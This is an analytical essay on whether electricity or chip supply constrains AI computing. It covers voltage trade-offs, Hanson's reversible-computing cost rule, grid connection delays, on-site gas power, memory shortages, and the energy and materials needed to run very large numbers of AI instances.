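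An algorithm that needs a tenth of the operations cuts equipment and electricity costs to a tenth, so the AI becomes ten times cheaper while energy's share of the cost stays the same. As an example of such savings, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders point out that a call-centre worker has to keep a visual cortex, a sense of smell and athletic reflexes running during every call, whereas an AI doing the job wouldn't need them.

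### Using more silicon to save energy

The table above assumes that engineers would keep running chips the same way after chip prices collapsed, but they probably wouldn't. When chips are cheap and electricity is expensive, it makes sense to buy more chips and run each one more slowly.

Slower chips can work at a lower voltage, and since a wire's energy use depends on the square of the voltage, a 20% cut saves 36%. The price is speed, because a transistor switches more slowly as its supply voltage gets closer to its threshold, the voltage at which it starts to conduct. A common approximation is

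maximum speed ∝ (V − threshold)² ÷ V

*Brain Efficiency* gives typical values of about 1 volt for the supply and perhaps 0.5 volts for the threshold. With these values, the formula gives the following costs for the same total computation, relative to running at 1 volt:

| Supply voltage | Speed | Energy per operation | Chips needed | Cost at a 10% energy share | Cost at a 92% energy share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
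| 1.0 V | 100% | 100% | 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.8 V | 45% | 64% | 2.2 | 2.06 | 0.77 |
| 0.7 V | 23% | 49% | 4.4 | 3.99 | 0.81 |

At today's prices, lowering the voltage to 0.8 volts would double the cost of computing, because the owner would need more than twice as many chips to save a little electricity. If equipment were 100 times cheaper, the same change would cut the cost by 23%, making computing nearly 12 times cheaper than today instead of 9 times. If equipment were 1,000 times cheaper, running at 0.7 volts would roughly halve the remaining cost, making computing 19 times cheaper than today.

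Allyn-Feuer and Sanders acknowledged this option and thought it could improve energy efficiency by a factor of two or more. The calculation supports their estimate at 0.7 volts, but it is slightly optimistic because it leaves out leakage, which wastes more energy per operation when operations take longer. Lower voltages give diminishing returns, since at 0.6 volts a chip would run at less than 7% of its original speed. Trading speed for efficiency therefore weakens the argument that energy will dominate the cost of computing, but it can't improve efficiency by orders of magnitude.

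The brain is an extreme case of the same trade-off. Its circuits run at about 70 millivolts, and its fastest neurons fire around 1,000 times a second, while computer chips run at billions of cycles a second. In *Brain Efficiency*, Cannell suggested that the brain is slow because this saves energy. It compensates with an enormous number of synapses working at once. The brain evolved to be large and slow because energy was scarce, whereas chip makers get as much work as they can out of each square millimetre of silicon because silicon is expensive.

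### Hanson's half-and-half rule

Reversible computing recovers most of a circuit's energy. In *A Future Of Pipes* (2013), the economist Robin Hanson concluded that the owner of a reversible computer would spend half the budget on computing hardware and half on energy and cooling.

The result follows from how reversible circuits lose energy. If a gate runs half as fast, each operation wastes half as much energy. It also does half as many operations an hour, so its energy use per hour falls to a quarter. Let p be the hourly cost of one processor, v its speed, and q × v² the hourly cost of its energy and cooling. Dividing both costs by the speed gives

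cost per operation = p ÷ v + q × v

Running a chip faster spreads the hardware cost over more operations but raises the energy cost of each. If p and q are both 1, the cost per operation is 2 at a speed of 1 and 2.5 at either double or half that speed. In general, the cost per operation is lowest when its hardware and energy parts are equal, and the minimum is 2√(pq).

Electricity would then remain half the cost of computing instead of taking 92% of the budget. If hardware gets 100 times cheaper, the owner runs it at a tenth of the speed and buys ten times as many processors for the same output, which cuts the cost per operation tenfold. If hardware then gets another 100 times cheaper, the cost falls tenfold again, whereas the cost of computing on an ordinary chip at a fixed voltage would barely fall. Likewise, if electricity cost 100 times as much, computing would cost only ten times as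 much.

In Hanson's world, owners would choose to spend 50% on energy whatever its price, so we couldn't tell from that share whether energy was scarce. The 50% also includes the machinery for generating power and removing heat, so the right comparison today is the upper estimate of 27% for electricity and its infrastructure, not the 7% for electricity alone.

Hanson expected most of the cooling equipment to be pipes, which might fill half the volume of a city packed with computers. He didn't think heat would limit the size of such a city. If the pipes branch like blood vessels, they take up the same additional fraction of the city's volume each time that volume doubles. He argued that the extra economic value of a bigger city would easily outweigh the lost space.

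The practical difficulties are larger than his formula suggests, because reversible circuits need extra logic. According to *Sandia talk*, a presentation on reversible computing, these circuits can still lower a system's total cost, depending on energy prices and cooling limits. Electricity is 7% of the cost, so companies have little reason to accept the extra hardware now.

Hanson's prediction that ordinary gates would reach the Landauer limit around 2035, after which only reversible designs could improve, also looks too early. If a tenth of Rubin's transistors switch in each cycle, the chip uses about 2 × 10^-17 joules per switch, nearly 8,000 times the limit. If energy efficiency improved by 40% a year, closing that gap would take until the 2050s, even if conventional chips could improve that far.

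### Why cheap electricity can still be scarce

AI companies may be unable to buy all the power they want at the current price, even if energy is 7% of the cost of computing, because that share depends on what they pay for the electricity they already get. If a utility makes new customers wait in line instead of letting them bid against each other, a shortage leads to long waits rather than high prices. Works in Progress' *Why American data centers can't plug in* (2026) describes the American problem this way, arguing that the country has enough electricity but can't get it to the data centres.

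Power can be worth far more than its price to someone who lacks it. *Speed-to-Power Dominates Energy Costs for AI Data Centers* uses a rental price of $2.40 per GPU-hour. At the average load in Epoch AI's model, a GB200 uses 1.7 kilowatt-hours of electricity an hour, including cooling. An owner with waiting customers would therefore gain from running idle chips at any electricity price below about $1.42 per kilowatt-hour, which is 17 times what Epoch AI assumes data centres pay.

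The study counts this lost income as part of the cost of electricity. In two of its cases, the result depends mostly on the hourly cost of an idle GPU. At $1 an hour, electricity effectively costs about 60 cents per kilowatt-hour, and at $4 an hour it costs between $1.85 and $1.96. Fuel and power plants alone would never cost that much.

Because energy is a small share of the cost of computing, AI companies can afford to pay extra to get power sooner. If electricity prices tripled, the cost of Epoch AI's data centre would rise by only 14%. *Thoughts on the AI buildout* estimates that power generation makes up about 7% of the cost of a data centre and argues that paying double for it could be worthwhile if the power came sooner. If the equipment lasts five years, adding 7% to the cost is equivalent to losing about four months of use. A company that already has its chips should therefore pay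 double for generation if this avoids a delay of more than about four months.

When power is scarce, efficiency is worth much more than the money it saves on electricity. Halving a chip's energy use would save an owner with plenty of power only 3.5% of total costs, but an owner limited to 100 megawatts could install twice as many chips and do twice the computation. This is why Google's chip designers can reasonably put performance per watt ahead of performance per dollar even though electricity is a minor expense. Rubin's two power settings offer a similar choice. At the lower setting, each chip is somewhat slower, but the same power can run 28% more chips.

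## Whether electricity limits AI development now

Energy's small share of the cost of computing doesn't show that companies can get all the electricity they want. Electricity is a binding constraint if more of it would yield more AI while everything else stayed the same. Chips and power are useless without each other, so a simple model is

running chips = the smaller of (chips delivered) and (available power ÷ power per chip)

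Suppose a company owns 100,000 GB200s, which need 2,930 watts each with cooling, or 293 megawatts in all. At a site with 250 megawatts, it can run about 85,000 of them. With 10% more power it could run about 8,500 more, but 10% more chips would sit unused. At a site with 350 megawatts, it could run all 100,000 with power to spare, so more chips would add computing but more power would not.

The boundary is less sharp in practice, because a company that is short of power can run its chips at a lower power setting or replace old ones with more efficient ones. Power and chips can also both limit the world's computing at the same time, because some companies may be short of power while others are short of chips. If power limited the sites with 40% of the world's capacity and chips limited the rest, 10% more power everywhere would yield about 4% more computing, and 10% more chips would yield about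 6%.

People who call power a bottleneck may mean that the world doesn't produce enough electricity, that electricity costs too much, or that data centres can't get it soon enough. The world does produce enough. In *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, the International Energy Agency (IEA) projects that all data centres, including those that don't run AI, will use 950 terawatt-hours (billion kilowatt-hours) in 2030, about 3% of the world's electricity.

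The price of electricity isn't the limit either. In Epoch AI's cost model, a 1-gigawatt data centre costs $8.5 billion a year, including $590 million for electricity, so doubling the electricity price would raise the total by 7%. If the data centre were finished but had no power, its other costs would come to about $660 million a month. A one-month wait for power would therefore cost more than doubling the electricity price would add in a year.

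Electricity could still limit AI development through time to power, the wait between deciding to build a data centre and having electricity for it. Live Science's *Computing power is no longer the AI bottleneck* quotes Juan Arismendi-Zambrano of University College Dublin, who blames the shortage more on local bottlenecks caused by fast construction than on any global lack of electricity. If he is right, some chips should be sitting idle for lack of power, and builders should be paying extra to get electricity sooner.

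### Forecasts for 2030 and results so far

In 2024 Epoch AI studied whether the computation in the largest training runs could keep growing fourfold a year until 2030. Meta had just trained its model Llama 3.1 405B on 16,000 H100s, which needed 27 megawatts. On trend, the largest run of 2030 would take 5,000 times as much computation, or 2 × 10^29 FLOP. Epoch AI expected chips to become 4 times as efficient, 8-bit numbers to save another factor of 2, and training runs to last 3 times as long. Together these would cut the power needed by a factor of 24:

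27 MW × 5,000 ÷ 24 ≈ 5,600 MW

That is roughly 6 gigawatts. Epoch AI then estimated how much power and how many chips a developer could get for a single run.

| Limit in 2030 | Supply for one run | Largest possible run, FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Power at one site | 1–5 GW | 10^28 to 3 × 10^29 |
| Power at several American sites | 2–45 GW | 2 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^30 |
| Chips | 20–400 million H100 equivalents | 10^29 to 5 × 10^30 |

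Epoch AI expected American data centres to grow from 40 to 90 gigawatts by 2030. Other uses would need 60, leaving 30 for AI. The best-supplied company could put about a quarter of that into one training run, so the central estimate for a run spread across several sites was 8 gigawatts. Epoch AI concluded that power would limit training first, then chips, and later latency. But the ranges for power and chips overlap so much that it is uncertain which of the two would come first.

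Later forecasts of power demand were higher. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), also from Epoch AI, extrapolated the growth of the largest systems since 2019. PYMNTS's *AI Supercomputers May Run Into Power Constraints by 2030* quotes its projection that the leading system in June 2030 would need 2 million chips, $200 billion and 9 gigawatts. Epoch AI thought companies could probably find the chips and the money but was less sure about the power, since 9 gigawatts is the output of nine nuclear reactors and more than any existing industrial site uses. A few months later, Epoch AI and the Electric Power Research Institute, an American research organisation, forecast that the largest training runs of 2030 would need 4 to 16 gigawatts. They extrapolated demand and did not model in detail whether anyone could supply it.

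| | Forecast for 2030 | Latest figure |
|---|---|---|
| Largest site | 1–5 GW | 1.04 GW (November 2026) |
| Leading system | 9 GW | 1.04 GW (November 2026) |
| Largest training run | 4–16 GW | about 0.3 GW (informal estimate, 2026) |
| All AI data centres | over 100 GW | about 30 GW (end of 2025) |

The first two figures are for New Carlisle and leave out cooling. Epoch AI puts the next largest sites, Colossus 2 and OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, at 946 and 824 megawatts. The 9-gigawatt projection assumed that power would double every year, which implies about 0.75 gigawatts for the leading system in November 2026, well below the real leader's power.

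The power capacity of the largest AI data center would have to double about every 14 months to reach 9 gigawatts by June 2030. It has doubled every 10 months since mid-2024, according to Epoch AI. But the largest site under construction, Microsoft's Fairwater in Wisconsin, should reach 2.26 gigawatts in 2028, which is a doubling in 16 months. Epoch AI lists planned sites only once construction has started, so someone could still build a larger one by 2028.

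Total capacity has also grown faster than the 2024 study expected. The study projected that American AI data centres would have about 30 gigawatts in 2030, and the whole world had that much by the end of 2025. If between half and three quarters of it was in the United States, as Epoch AI's other estimates suggest, the country had 15 to 22 gigawatts five years before the projection's date. Builders have found power faster than forecast, but capacity might have grown faster still if more power had been available, so rapid growth alone doesn't show that power wasn't a limit.

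### Waiting for the grid

*The Electricity Supply Bottleneck on U.S. AI Dominance*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, assumes that electricity is the tightest constraint on American computing capacity. A Stanford web page reaches a similar conclusion because chip production grows by 45% a year, energy capacity grows by only 15%, and total computing can grow only as fast as its slowest input.

AI uses a small part of the electricity supply, so its electricity use can grow much faster than the total supply by taking a larger share. Comparing the two growth rates is misleading because the comparison applies only if AI already uses all the available energy. More efficient chips also need less energy for each operation.

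Delivery times are better evidence. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the largest sites go from empty land to operation in under two years. Much of the electrical equipment takes longer to arrive. *The IEA Weighs in*, a commentary on the International Energy Agency's April 2026 report, gives two to three years for transformers and five years for gas turbines. A company that ordered a turbine when it broke ground could finish its data centre three years before the turbine arrived. Turbine orders rose 70% in 2025, according to the agency.

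Tom's Hardware's *AI data center power demand will double by 2030* reports that renewable power plants take one to five years to build and that transmission lines can take three to five times as long. Semafor's *Global electricity demand to surge through 2030, report finds* (2026) describes record queues of power plants waiting to connect to congested grids. These waits can keep electricity from reaching customers even when the plant already exists.

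In its *World Energy Outlook* of November 2026, the IEA said planned data centres in Denmark, Finland, Northern Virginia and Texas would need far more power than the grids there can now support at their peak, according to Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030* (2026). The agency doesn't expect companies to build all of them.

Plans also overstate how much electricity the data centres will use. Tom's Hardware reports that the IEA puts data-centre capacity at 120 gigawatts today, with another 120 to come by 2030. Yet the agency expects data centres to use 1,000 terawatt-hours in 2030, an average of 114 gigawatts, or less than half of the 240 available. Data-centre operators often ask for a larger connection than they need at first and fill the building over several years. In the meantime, grid operators have to reserve power that nobody uses.

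### Opposition from neighbours

Local opposition can lengthen the wait. The IEA reported in April 2026 that communities were opposing data centres as worries grew about the effects on living costs and the environment. Tom's Hardware reports that residents blame data centres for higher utility bills, and that an extended moratorium can delay a large project.

Builders might avoid some of this opposition by moving far from cities, but few do. In *Key questions on energy and AI*, a presentation for the IEA, Kauf (2026) counts 21 large AI sites under construction in America. Nineteen of them are within 65 kilometres of a city of at least 100,000 people.

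The complaint that data centres raise electricity bills has some basis where the grid needs expensive upgrades and the operator spreads the cost over all its customers. But the IEA found no clear relationship so far between data centre growth and higher electricity prices. A data centre that uses spare capacity and pays its share can lower other customers' bills.

### Microsoft's unused chips

Microsoft provided the most direct evidence of chips going unused for lack of power. In late 2025 its chief executive, Satya Nadella, said the company might have chips in storage that it couldn't plug in because it lacked finished data centres with electricity.

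El Balad's *نقص الرقائق الإلكترونية يهدد خطط مايكروسوفت للتوسع في الذكاء الاصطناعي*, an Arabic news report from August 2026, repeats the remark and describes internal documents that the *Guardian* had seen. They show about 2.2 million AI chips in Microsoft's data centres. Microsoft calls estimates of its chip numbers inaccurate, but says it added 5 gigawatts of data-centre capacity in two years. Epoch AI's 2024 study allowed 1,700 watts for an H100 with its supporting equipment and cooling. At that rate, 2.2 million chips would need 3.7 gigawatts, less than the capacity Microsoft says it added.

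Some of the new capacity may therefore be empty. Experts consulted by the *Guardian* suspected that part of it wasn't fully in service because power and other infrastructure were hard to provide. The gap could also mean that Microsoft has too few chips to fill the buildings that have power, or that it uses some of them for ordinary cloud computing. According to El Balad's headline, the cause is a shortage of chips.

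Microsoft's spending suggests that its 2025 problem has eased. According to UDN's *微軟資本支出低於預期*, about 75% of Microsoft's capital spending now goes to short-lived equipment such as GPUs, up from 50% a year earlier. Microsoft would be unlikely to shift its budget towards buying more chips if they were still piling up in storage.

*Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reports that Microsoft cut its spending forecast from $175 billion to $170 billion in October because other companies delivered capacity late. Microsoft's finance chief, Amy Hood, said the delays involved firms that rent out GPUs. Those firms could have been short of power, buildings or chips.

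### Ways around the grid

Epoch AI argued in December 2025 that people overrate America's power problem. American electricity supply had been flat for decades, but so had demand, and inflation-adjusted prices had barely changed. This suggests that utilities lacked a reason to build rather than the ability. Epoch AI assumed that American AI would need 100 gigawatts by 2030 and looked for ways to supply it.

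Natural gas is the most common way to add power. GE Vernova and Siemens, two of the three largest turbine makers, plan to produce turbines for more than 200 gigawatts by 2030. But they sell worldwide, and American customers provide only 20% to 40% of their revenue. If Americans bought the same share of the turbines, they would get 40 to 80 gigawatts. Grid planners count on about 80% of a gas plant's capacity at peak demand, which leaves 32 to 64 gigawatts.

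Solar panels could add 200 gigawatts of capacity in five years at the 2024 pace of installation. Epoch AI divides this figure by five because panels produce nothing at night and little in bad weather.

Data centres can also free up power by using less when demand peaks. Utilities build enough capacity for the hottest afternoons, so some of it is idle most of the time. A study cited by Epoch AI found that American grids could supply another 76 gigawatts if the new data centres cut their annual electricity use by 0.25%. They would make partial cuts during about 85 hours of the year.

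| Source | Power for the United States by 2030 |
|---|---|
| Gas turbines, with the discount for exports | 32–64 GW |
| Solar | 40 GW |
| Flexible demand | 76 GW |
| Total | 148–180 GW |

The potential new power supply totals well above 100 gigawatts, but homes and factories will also need power from some of the turbines and panels. Without flexible demand, the total falls to between 72 and 104 gigawatts, so Epoch AI's optimism depends heavily on a method that nobody has tried on this scale. Epoch AI warns that the study behind the 76-gigawatt estimate for flexible demand may be too optimistic.

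Data centres could cut their electricity use at peak times at little cost. Giving up 0.25% of a year's computing would cost the owner of a 1-gigawatt data centre about $21 million, while a doubling of electricity prices would cost $590 million. Large training runs already have to stop and restart when chips fail, so interruptions are a familiar problem. Google has agreed to reduce its electricity use at peak times in Indiana and Tennessee. But technology companies objected when PJM, the largest American grid operator, proposed cuts that could become compulsory if too few data centres volunteered.

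### What builders pay for speed

Builders who don't want to wait for a grid connection can put a power plant next to the data centre. Many choose small turbines based on jet engines. These sometimes cost over 50% more than the large turbines that utilities prefer, but they can be running 18 to 24 months after the order instead of 36 to 48. Elon Musk's company xAI rented gas turbines, started running some before it had permits, and took apart a foreign power plant to ship it to the United States.

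A plant that serves a single data centre also needs spare machines for breakdowns and sudden changes in load. The IEA estimates that builders have to install 30% to 70% more capacity than the data centre uses. This helps explain why *Speed-to-Power Dominates Energy Costs for AI Data Centers* gives high estimates for the cost of electricity from new gas plants. The estimates are 70% to 150% above the grid price in Epoch AI's model, which would raise the cost of computing by 5% to 10%.

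Builders pay this premium, which shows that getting power sooner matters to them. It also shows that money can shorten the wait, at least for the first buyers. As more companies do this, they compete for the same turbines, and the IEA doubts that on-site power will be faster for the industry as a whole.

Most of the planned on-site power is not yet under construction. Kauf counts 47 gigawatts of proposed and active gas projects at American data centres. *The IEA Weighs in* reports a total of 70 gigawatts of proposed on-site power, of which companies were building only 5.6. The IEA expects 15 to 27 gigawatts of on-site gas power to serve data centres by 2030.

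Solar farms with batteries and some gas for backup could avoid the turbine shortage. A 2024 report that Epoch AI cites found room for more than 1,000 gigawatts of such systems in the American Southwest and estimated that each would take about two years. But they need a lot of land, since panels for 2 gigawatts cover an area the size of Manhattan. When Epoch AI wrote, it knew of no plans for a gigawatt-scale data centre that would run mainly on solar power.

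Epoch AI concluded overall that power problems would delay data centres by months, not years. The record sites of 2026 are consistent with that so far, but companies planned most of them before the wait for turbines grew to five years.

### Memory and packaging

Chips have also become harder to get. An accelerator needs high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging, the manufacturing step that joins the memory to the processor. In a 2024 study, Epoch AI had already identified these as the main limits on chip production. According to the IEA, a shortage of high-bandwidth memory developed in the six months before April 2026 and will probably last until at least the end of 2027.

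Buyers wait one to two years for high-end memory, according to *The IEA Weighs in*. Hood also said higher memory and storage costs were one reason Microsoft's spending would rise in 2027.

The supply of AI chips has kept growing despite the shortage. Epoch AI found in October 2026 that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPUs, shipped about 800,000 of them in the third quarter, 65% more than in the second. But demand for AI-generated text has grown much faster than the capacity to produce it, so customers would use more chips if they could get them.

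In its November outlook, the IEA expects shortages of chip packaging, memory and power equipment to persist in the coming years, and it forecasts lower electricity use because of them. Chips that are never installed draw no power, so slow growth in electricity use can result from a shortage of either chips or power.

### Training the leading model

Electricity doesn't currently limit individual leading training runs. The informal estimate for training Anthropic's Mythos was 300 megawatts for three months, and the New Carlisle site has more than three times that much power for computing equipment. A developer could train a model three times as large at an existing site if it were willing to take chips away from serving customers and running experiments.

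Power will become scarcer if training keeps growing. Epoch AI and the Electric Power Research Institute expected the power needed for the largest runs to grow 2.2- to 2.9-fold a year. At that rate, the largest run would go from 300 megawatts in 2026 to between 1.5 and 2.5 gigawatts in 2028. The largest data centre, Fairwater, should have 2.26 gigawatts that year, so a single run could need most or all of its power.

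Developers could then split a training run across several sites. Epoch AI has described how a dozen sites spread over thousands of kilometres could share a 10-gigawatt run, though it expects companies to build multi-gigawatt sites first. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* estimates that a leading run used about 2.5% of the world's installed AI computing capacity while it was running. A developer can therefore expand its training runs faster than the world's power supply grows by taking a larger share, as long as its investors are willing to pay.

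A shortage of electricity is therefore unlikely to stop the first developer from building AGI in the next two years. It could still slow progress indirectly, because researchers need computing power for experiments and compete for it with paying customers.

### Running AI for everyone

Power is a more serious limit on total deployment. Three quarters of the 120 gigawatts that the IEA expects to be added by 2030 would serve AI. Those 90 gigawatts would raise AI's total from 30 gigawatts at the end of 2025 to about 120, which is growth of 32% a year. If chips also become 40% more efficient each year, AI computing would grow about 85% a year.

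That is slower than the recent growth in the computing capacity of the leading AI chips, which *AI in 2030* projected would continue at 2.3-fold a year. After four years at 1.85-fold, there would be only about 40% as much AI computing capacity as at 2.3-fold. The IEA's bottlenecks would therefore slow AI deployment considerably but not stop it.

Nobody can say exactly how much of the slowdown comes from power and how much from chips, because companies don't publish how many chips they have in storage or how many powered halls are empty. A rough version of the 10% test is still possible. Another 10% of the power that AI data centres had at the end of 2025 would be 3 gigawatts, enough for about a million GB200s. At $3 million for a rack of 72, they would cost $43 billion. AI companies could probably find the money, but manufacturers short of memory and packaging would struggle to deliver a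 million extra GPUs quickly.

If the same million GPUs arrived without any extra power, their owners could replace older chips, run more chips at lower power settings, rent generators, or agree to cut their electricity use at peak times. Each option has drawbacks and would only partly make up for the missing power, but a power shortage has more workarounds than a memory shortage. In late 2026, extra chips would therefore probably yield somewhat more AI worldwide than extra power. A year earlier, when Nadella made his remark and the memory shortage was just starting, extra power may well have yielded more.

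Money is also a limit, though apparently a looser one. Fitzgerald reports that Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta spent over $210 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier, and expect to spend $720 billion to $740 billion over the year. At $35 billion to $60 billion per gigawatt, that would pay for 12 to 21 gigawatts if all of it went to AI data centres. The IEA's 90 gigawatts by 2030 average about 22 a year worldwide, so these four companies could pay for more than half. Epoch AI's study of Anthropic's expansion found that financing was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle. But the IEA notes that data centres now cost more than companies can pay from their own funds, so construction could slow quickly if investors lost confidence.

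### Differences between countries

American companies can buy the best chips, so delays in getting power affect them more than companies elsewhere. The delays vary within the country and are among the worst in Northern Virginia and Texas. They affect a company less if it can build in any state than if it needs to be near a particular city.

In China, the supply of chips limits AI development. Electricity is plentiful there, but a new Huawei data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has only 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2, according to Epoch AI. Another gigawatt at Horinger would do little for Chinese AI unless Huawei could make enough chips to use it.

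Denmark and Finland have a smaller version of the American problem. Developers there want to connect far more data centres than the grid can support, although foreign companies that can't get a connection can build elsewhere.

### The price of an efficient chip

Scarce power makes an efficient chip more valuable. In Epoch AI's model, a GPU costs $2.03 an hour to own and run, of which 14 cents is electricity. If a rival chip did the same work on half the power, it would be worth 7 cents an hour more to an owner with plenty of power.

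An owner who has run out of power can replace each old GPU with two of the new ones. At a rental price of $2.40, the old GPU earns a profit of 37 cents an hour, so each new chip has to earn only half of that for the pair to match it. The owner can therefore pay about 18 cents an hour extra for each new chip, plus the 7 cents that it saves on electricity.

| Rental price per hour | Extra value with plenty of power | Extra value with limited power |
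|---|---|---|
| $2.40 | 7 cents | 26 cents |
| $4.00 | 7 cents | $1.06 |

The extra value of efficiency grows with the rental price, because each unit of power then earns more. When demand for computing is very high, efficiency can be worth 15 times what it saves on the electricity bill. The table slightly understates the benefit in both cases, since a chip that draws less power also needs less cooling equipment.

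Limited power also shortens the time that old chips stay in use. The 2,930 watts that one GB200 needs at a site could instead run slightly more than one Rubin, giving four times as many 8-bit operations as the GB200. An owner with spare power would keep the GB200 and add the Rubin, but one without it may have to unplug a GB200 that still works and earns money to free power for a Rubin.

Software can have the same effect as a better chip. CSIS's *The Rise of “Watt’s Law”* argues that a system's peak speed matters less than whether it can keep working instead of wasting power while it waits for memory, networks or storage. Sites also differ in how much computing they get from their power. Epoch AI expected Colossus 2 to reach the equivalent of 1.1 million H100s in July 2026 and New Carlisle to reach 820,000 in June. That would give Colossus 2 a third more computing capacity on 9% less power.

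Owners can collect this premium only if they can buy enough chips to use the power they free up. If the memory shortage keeps an owner from buying the second chip, the first is again worth only 7 cents an hour more than the old GPU.

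## The energy and materials needed as AI is scaled up

A site the size of New Carlisle could run a million human-equivalent AIs that draw 1 kilowatt each. A billion would need about a thousand such sites. The table shows the total power, including cooling, for three numbers of AIs and three levels of power per AI. The lowest level, 1 kilowatt, is what Cannell estimated, and it is within the range for a day of software work by current agents. The middle level, 20 kilowatts, is what Byrnes's server drew, and the highest, 1 megawatt, represents a much less efficient machine.

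| Number of AIs | 1 kW each | 20 kW each | 1 MW each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 1 GW | 20 GW | 1,000 GW |
| 100 million | 100 GW | 2,000 GW | 100,000 GW |
| 1 billion | 1,000 GW | 20,000 GW | 1,000,000 GW |

A billion AIs running day and night would work 8.8 trillion hours a year. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders estimate that all the world's workers put in about 10 trillion.

Data centres of all kinds used about 485 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025, an average of 55 gigawatts. The world generates roughly 31,500 terawatt-hours a year, or 3,600 gigawatts on average. Sunlight delivers 1,361 watts to each square metre that faces the Sun, so the whole Earth receives about 174 million gigawatts.

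| Total AI power | Compared with data centres in 2025 | Compared with world electricity | Share of sunlight reaching Earth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 GW | 2% | 0.03% | negligible |
| 20 GW | 36% | 0.6% | negligible |
| 100 GW | 1.8 times | 3% | negligible |
| 1,000 GW | 18 times | 28% | 0.0006% |
| 2,000 GW | 36 times | 56% | 0.001% |
| 20,000 GW | 360 times | 5.6 times | 0.01% |
| 100,000 GW | 1,800 times | 28 times | 0.06% |
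| 1,000,000 GW | 18,000 times | 280 times | 0.6% |

A billion AIs using 1 kilowatt each would need little more than a quarter of the electricity the world generates today. At 20 kilowatts each, they would need 20,000 gigawatts, far more than the world generates. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (Sharma, 2026) estimates that people use about 20,000 gigawatts of energy in all forms, including fuel for cars and heating, so these AIs would double total energy use.

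The 1-megawatt column is less realistic because each AI would use $100 of electricity an hour. Companies would run such AIs only for unusually valuable work, so cost would limit their number long before the electricity supply did.

### What one gigawatt takes

NVIDIA's figure of 2,500 watts of site power per Rubin implies 400,000 chips per gigawatt. *GPU Cost per kW_IT* gives 180 to 220 kilowatts for a rack of 72, or 330,000 to 400,000 chips per gigawatt before accounting for cooling.

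A gigawatt of Rubin chips takes about 55,000 wafers from TSMC's 3-nanometre process, 6,000 from its older 5-nanometre process and 170,000 wafers of memory, according to figures from SemiAnalysis founder Dylan Patel listed in Kandek (2026). A wafer is a 30-centimetre disc of silicon from which factories cut chips. The finest circuit patterns have to be printed with extreme ultraviolet light, using EUV scanners that only the Dutch company ASML makes. A gigawatt of chips takes about 2 million passes through these scanners, enough to occupy 3.5 machines for a year.

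These figures may be too high. They imply only about seven Rubins per 3-nanometre wafer, whereas Allyn-Feuer and Sanders assumed 50 H100s per wafer. Part of the difference arises because a Rubin contains two large pieces of silicon instead of one. SemiAnalysis' *The Great AI Silicon Shortage* also notes that the ordinary processors and network switches in a Rubin rack use the same process. But Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's figures for scanners imply about twice as many passes per machine each year, so a gigawatt might need fewer than two scanners.

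The cost of a gigawatt of data center capacity is uncertain. According to *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost* (2025), the broker Bernstein estimates $35 billion and NVIDIA $50 billion to $60 billion. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* gives $38 billion, and its *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* gives $44 billion, including $30 billion for computing equipment.

A Microsoft data centre in Chicago, often used as a reference point, reportedly used 27 tonnes of copper per megawatt. AI sites may need less per megawatt because they fit more computing into each building. The electricity could come from gas turbines, with 30% to 70% extra capacity to cover breakdowns, or from solar panels, which produce about a fifth of their rated power on average. The table multiplies the amounts for one gigawatt by 1,000, enough for a billion AIs at 1 kilowatt each.

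| | For 1 GW | For 1,000 GW | Recent world output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerators | 330,000–400,000 | 330–400 million | millions a year |
| Most advanced chip wafers | 55,000 | 55 million | about 2 million (2022) |
| Memory wafers | 170,000 | 170 million | roughly 20 million a year |
| EUV scanners, working for a year | 3.5 | 3,500 | about 300 in use |
| Copper | 27,000 tonnes | 27 million tonnes | 23 million tonnes a year |
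| Gas turbines | 1.3–1.7 GW | 1,300–1,700 GW | about 40 GW a year planned by two large makers |
| Or solar panels | 5 GW | 5,000 GW | about 600 GW (2024) |
| Land for the panels | 150 km² | 150,000 km² | |
| Money | $35–60 billion | $35–60 trillion | about $730 billion (four companies, 2026) |

Silicon is the hardest of these materials to supply. A thousand gigawatts of AI would take a little over a year's worth of copper mining and about eight years of solar panel production at the 2024 rate. The chips would take 27 years of advanced wafer production at the 2022 rate, or nearly 12 years of work by every EUV scanner now in use. If an AI needs only a kilowatt, manufacturing seems to be a harder problem than energy at this scale, contrary to what Allyn-Feuer and Sanders expected.

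### How fast production has grown

The table compares growth rates for the main inputs. The EUV figures for 2022 come from Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, and those for 2026 and later come from Patel.

| | Period | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA's data-centre revenue | 5.5 years to 2023 | 50% |
| Solar capacity | 2010–2024 | about 33% |
| EUV scanners in use | 2022–2026 | about 23% |
| EUV scanners shipped | 2026–2030, forecast | at most 9% |
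| World electricity | 1950–1970, its fastest growth | about 8% |
| Copper mined | 2000–2024 | 2–3% |

Individual sites have grown much faster than any of these. Epoch AI found that the record for computing capacity in one data centre doubled every seven months, and Quartz (2026) reports that xAI aimed to take Colossus 2 to a gigawatt in 12 months. ITPro's *$200 billion to build a data center?* attributes the growth of the largest systems about equally to better chips and to more chips, at 1.6-fold a year each.

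AI companies have also taken chip production away from other customers. In 2023 Allyn-Feuer and Sanders estimated that NVIDIA used about 0.5% of the most advanced wafers, so in theory it could expand a hundredfold by displacing phone and laptop chips. Some of this displacement has now happened. Kandek reports that TSMC and others are making fewer chips for phones and that the phone maker Xiaomi is cutting production by half. Once AI has taken most of the wafers, though, the supply of AI chips can grow only as fast as the chip industry does.

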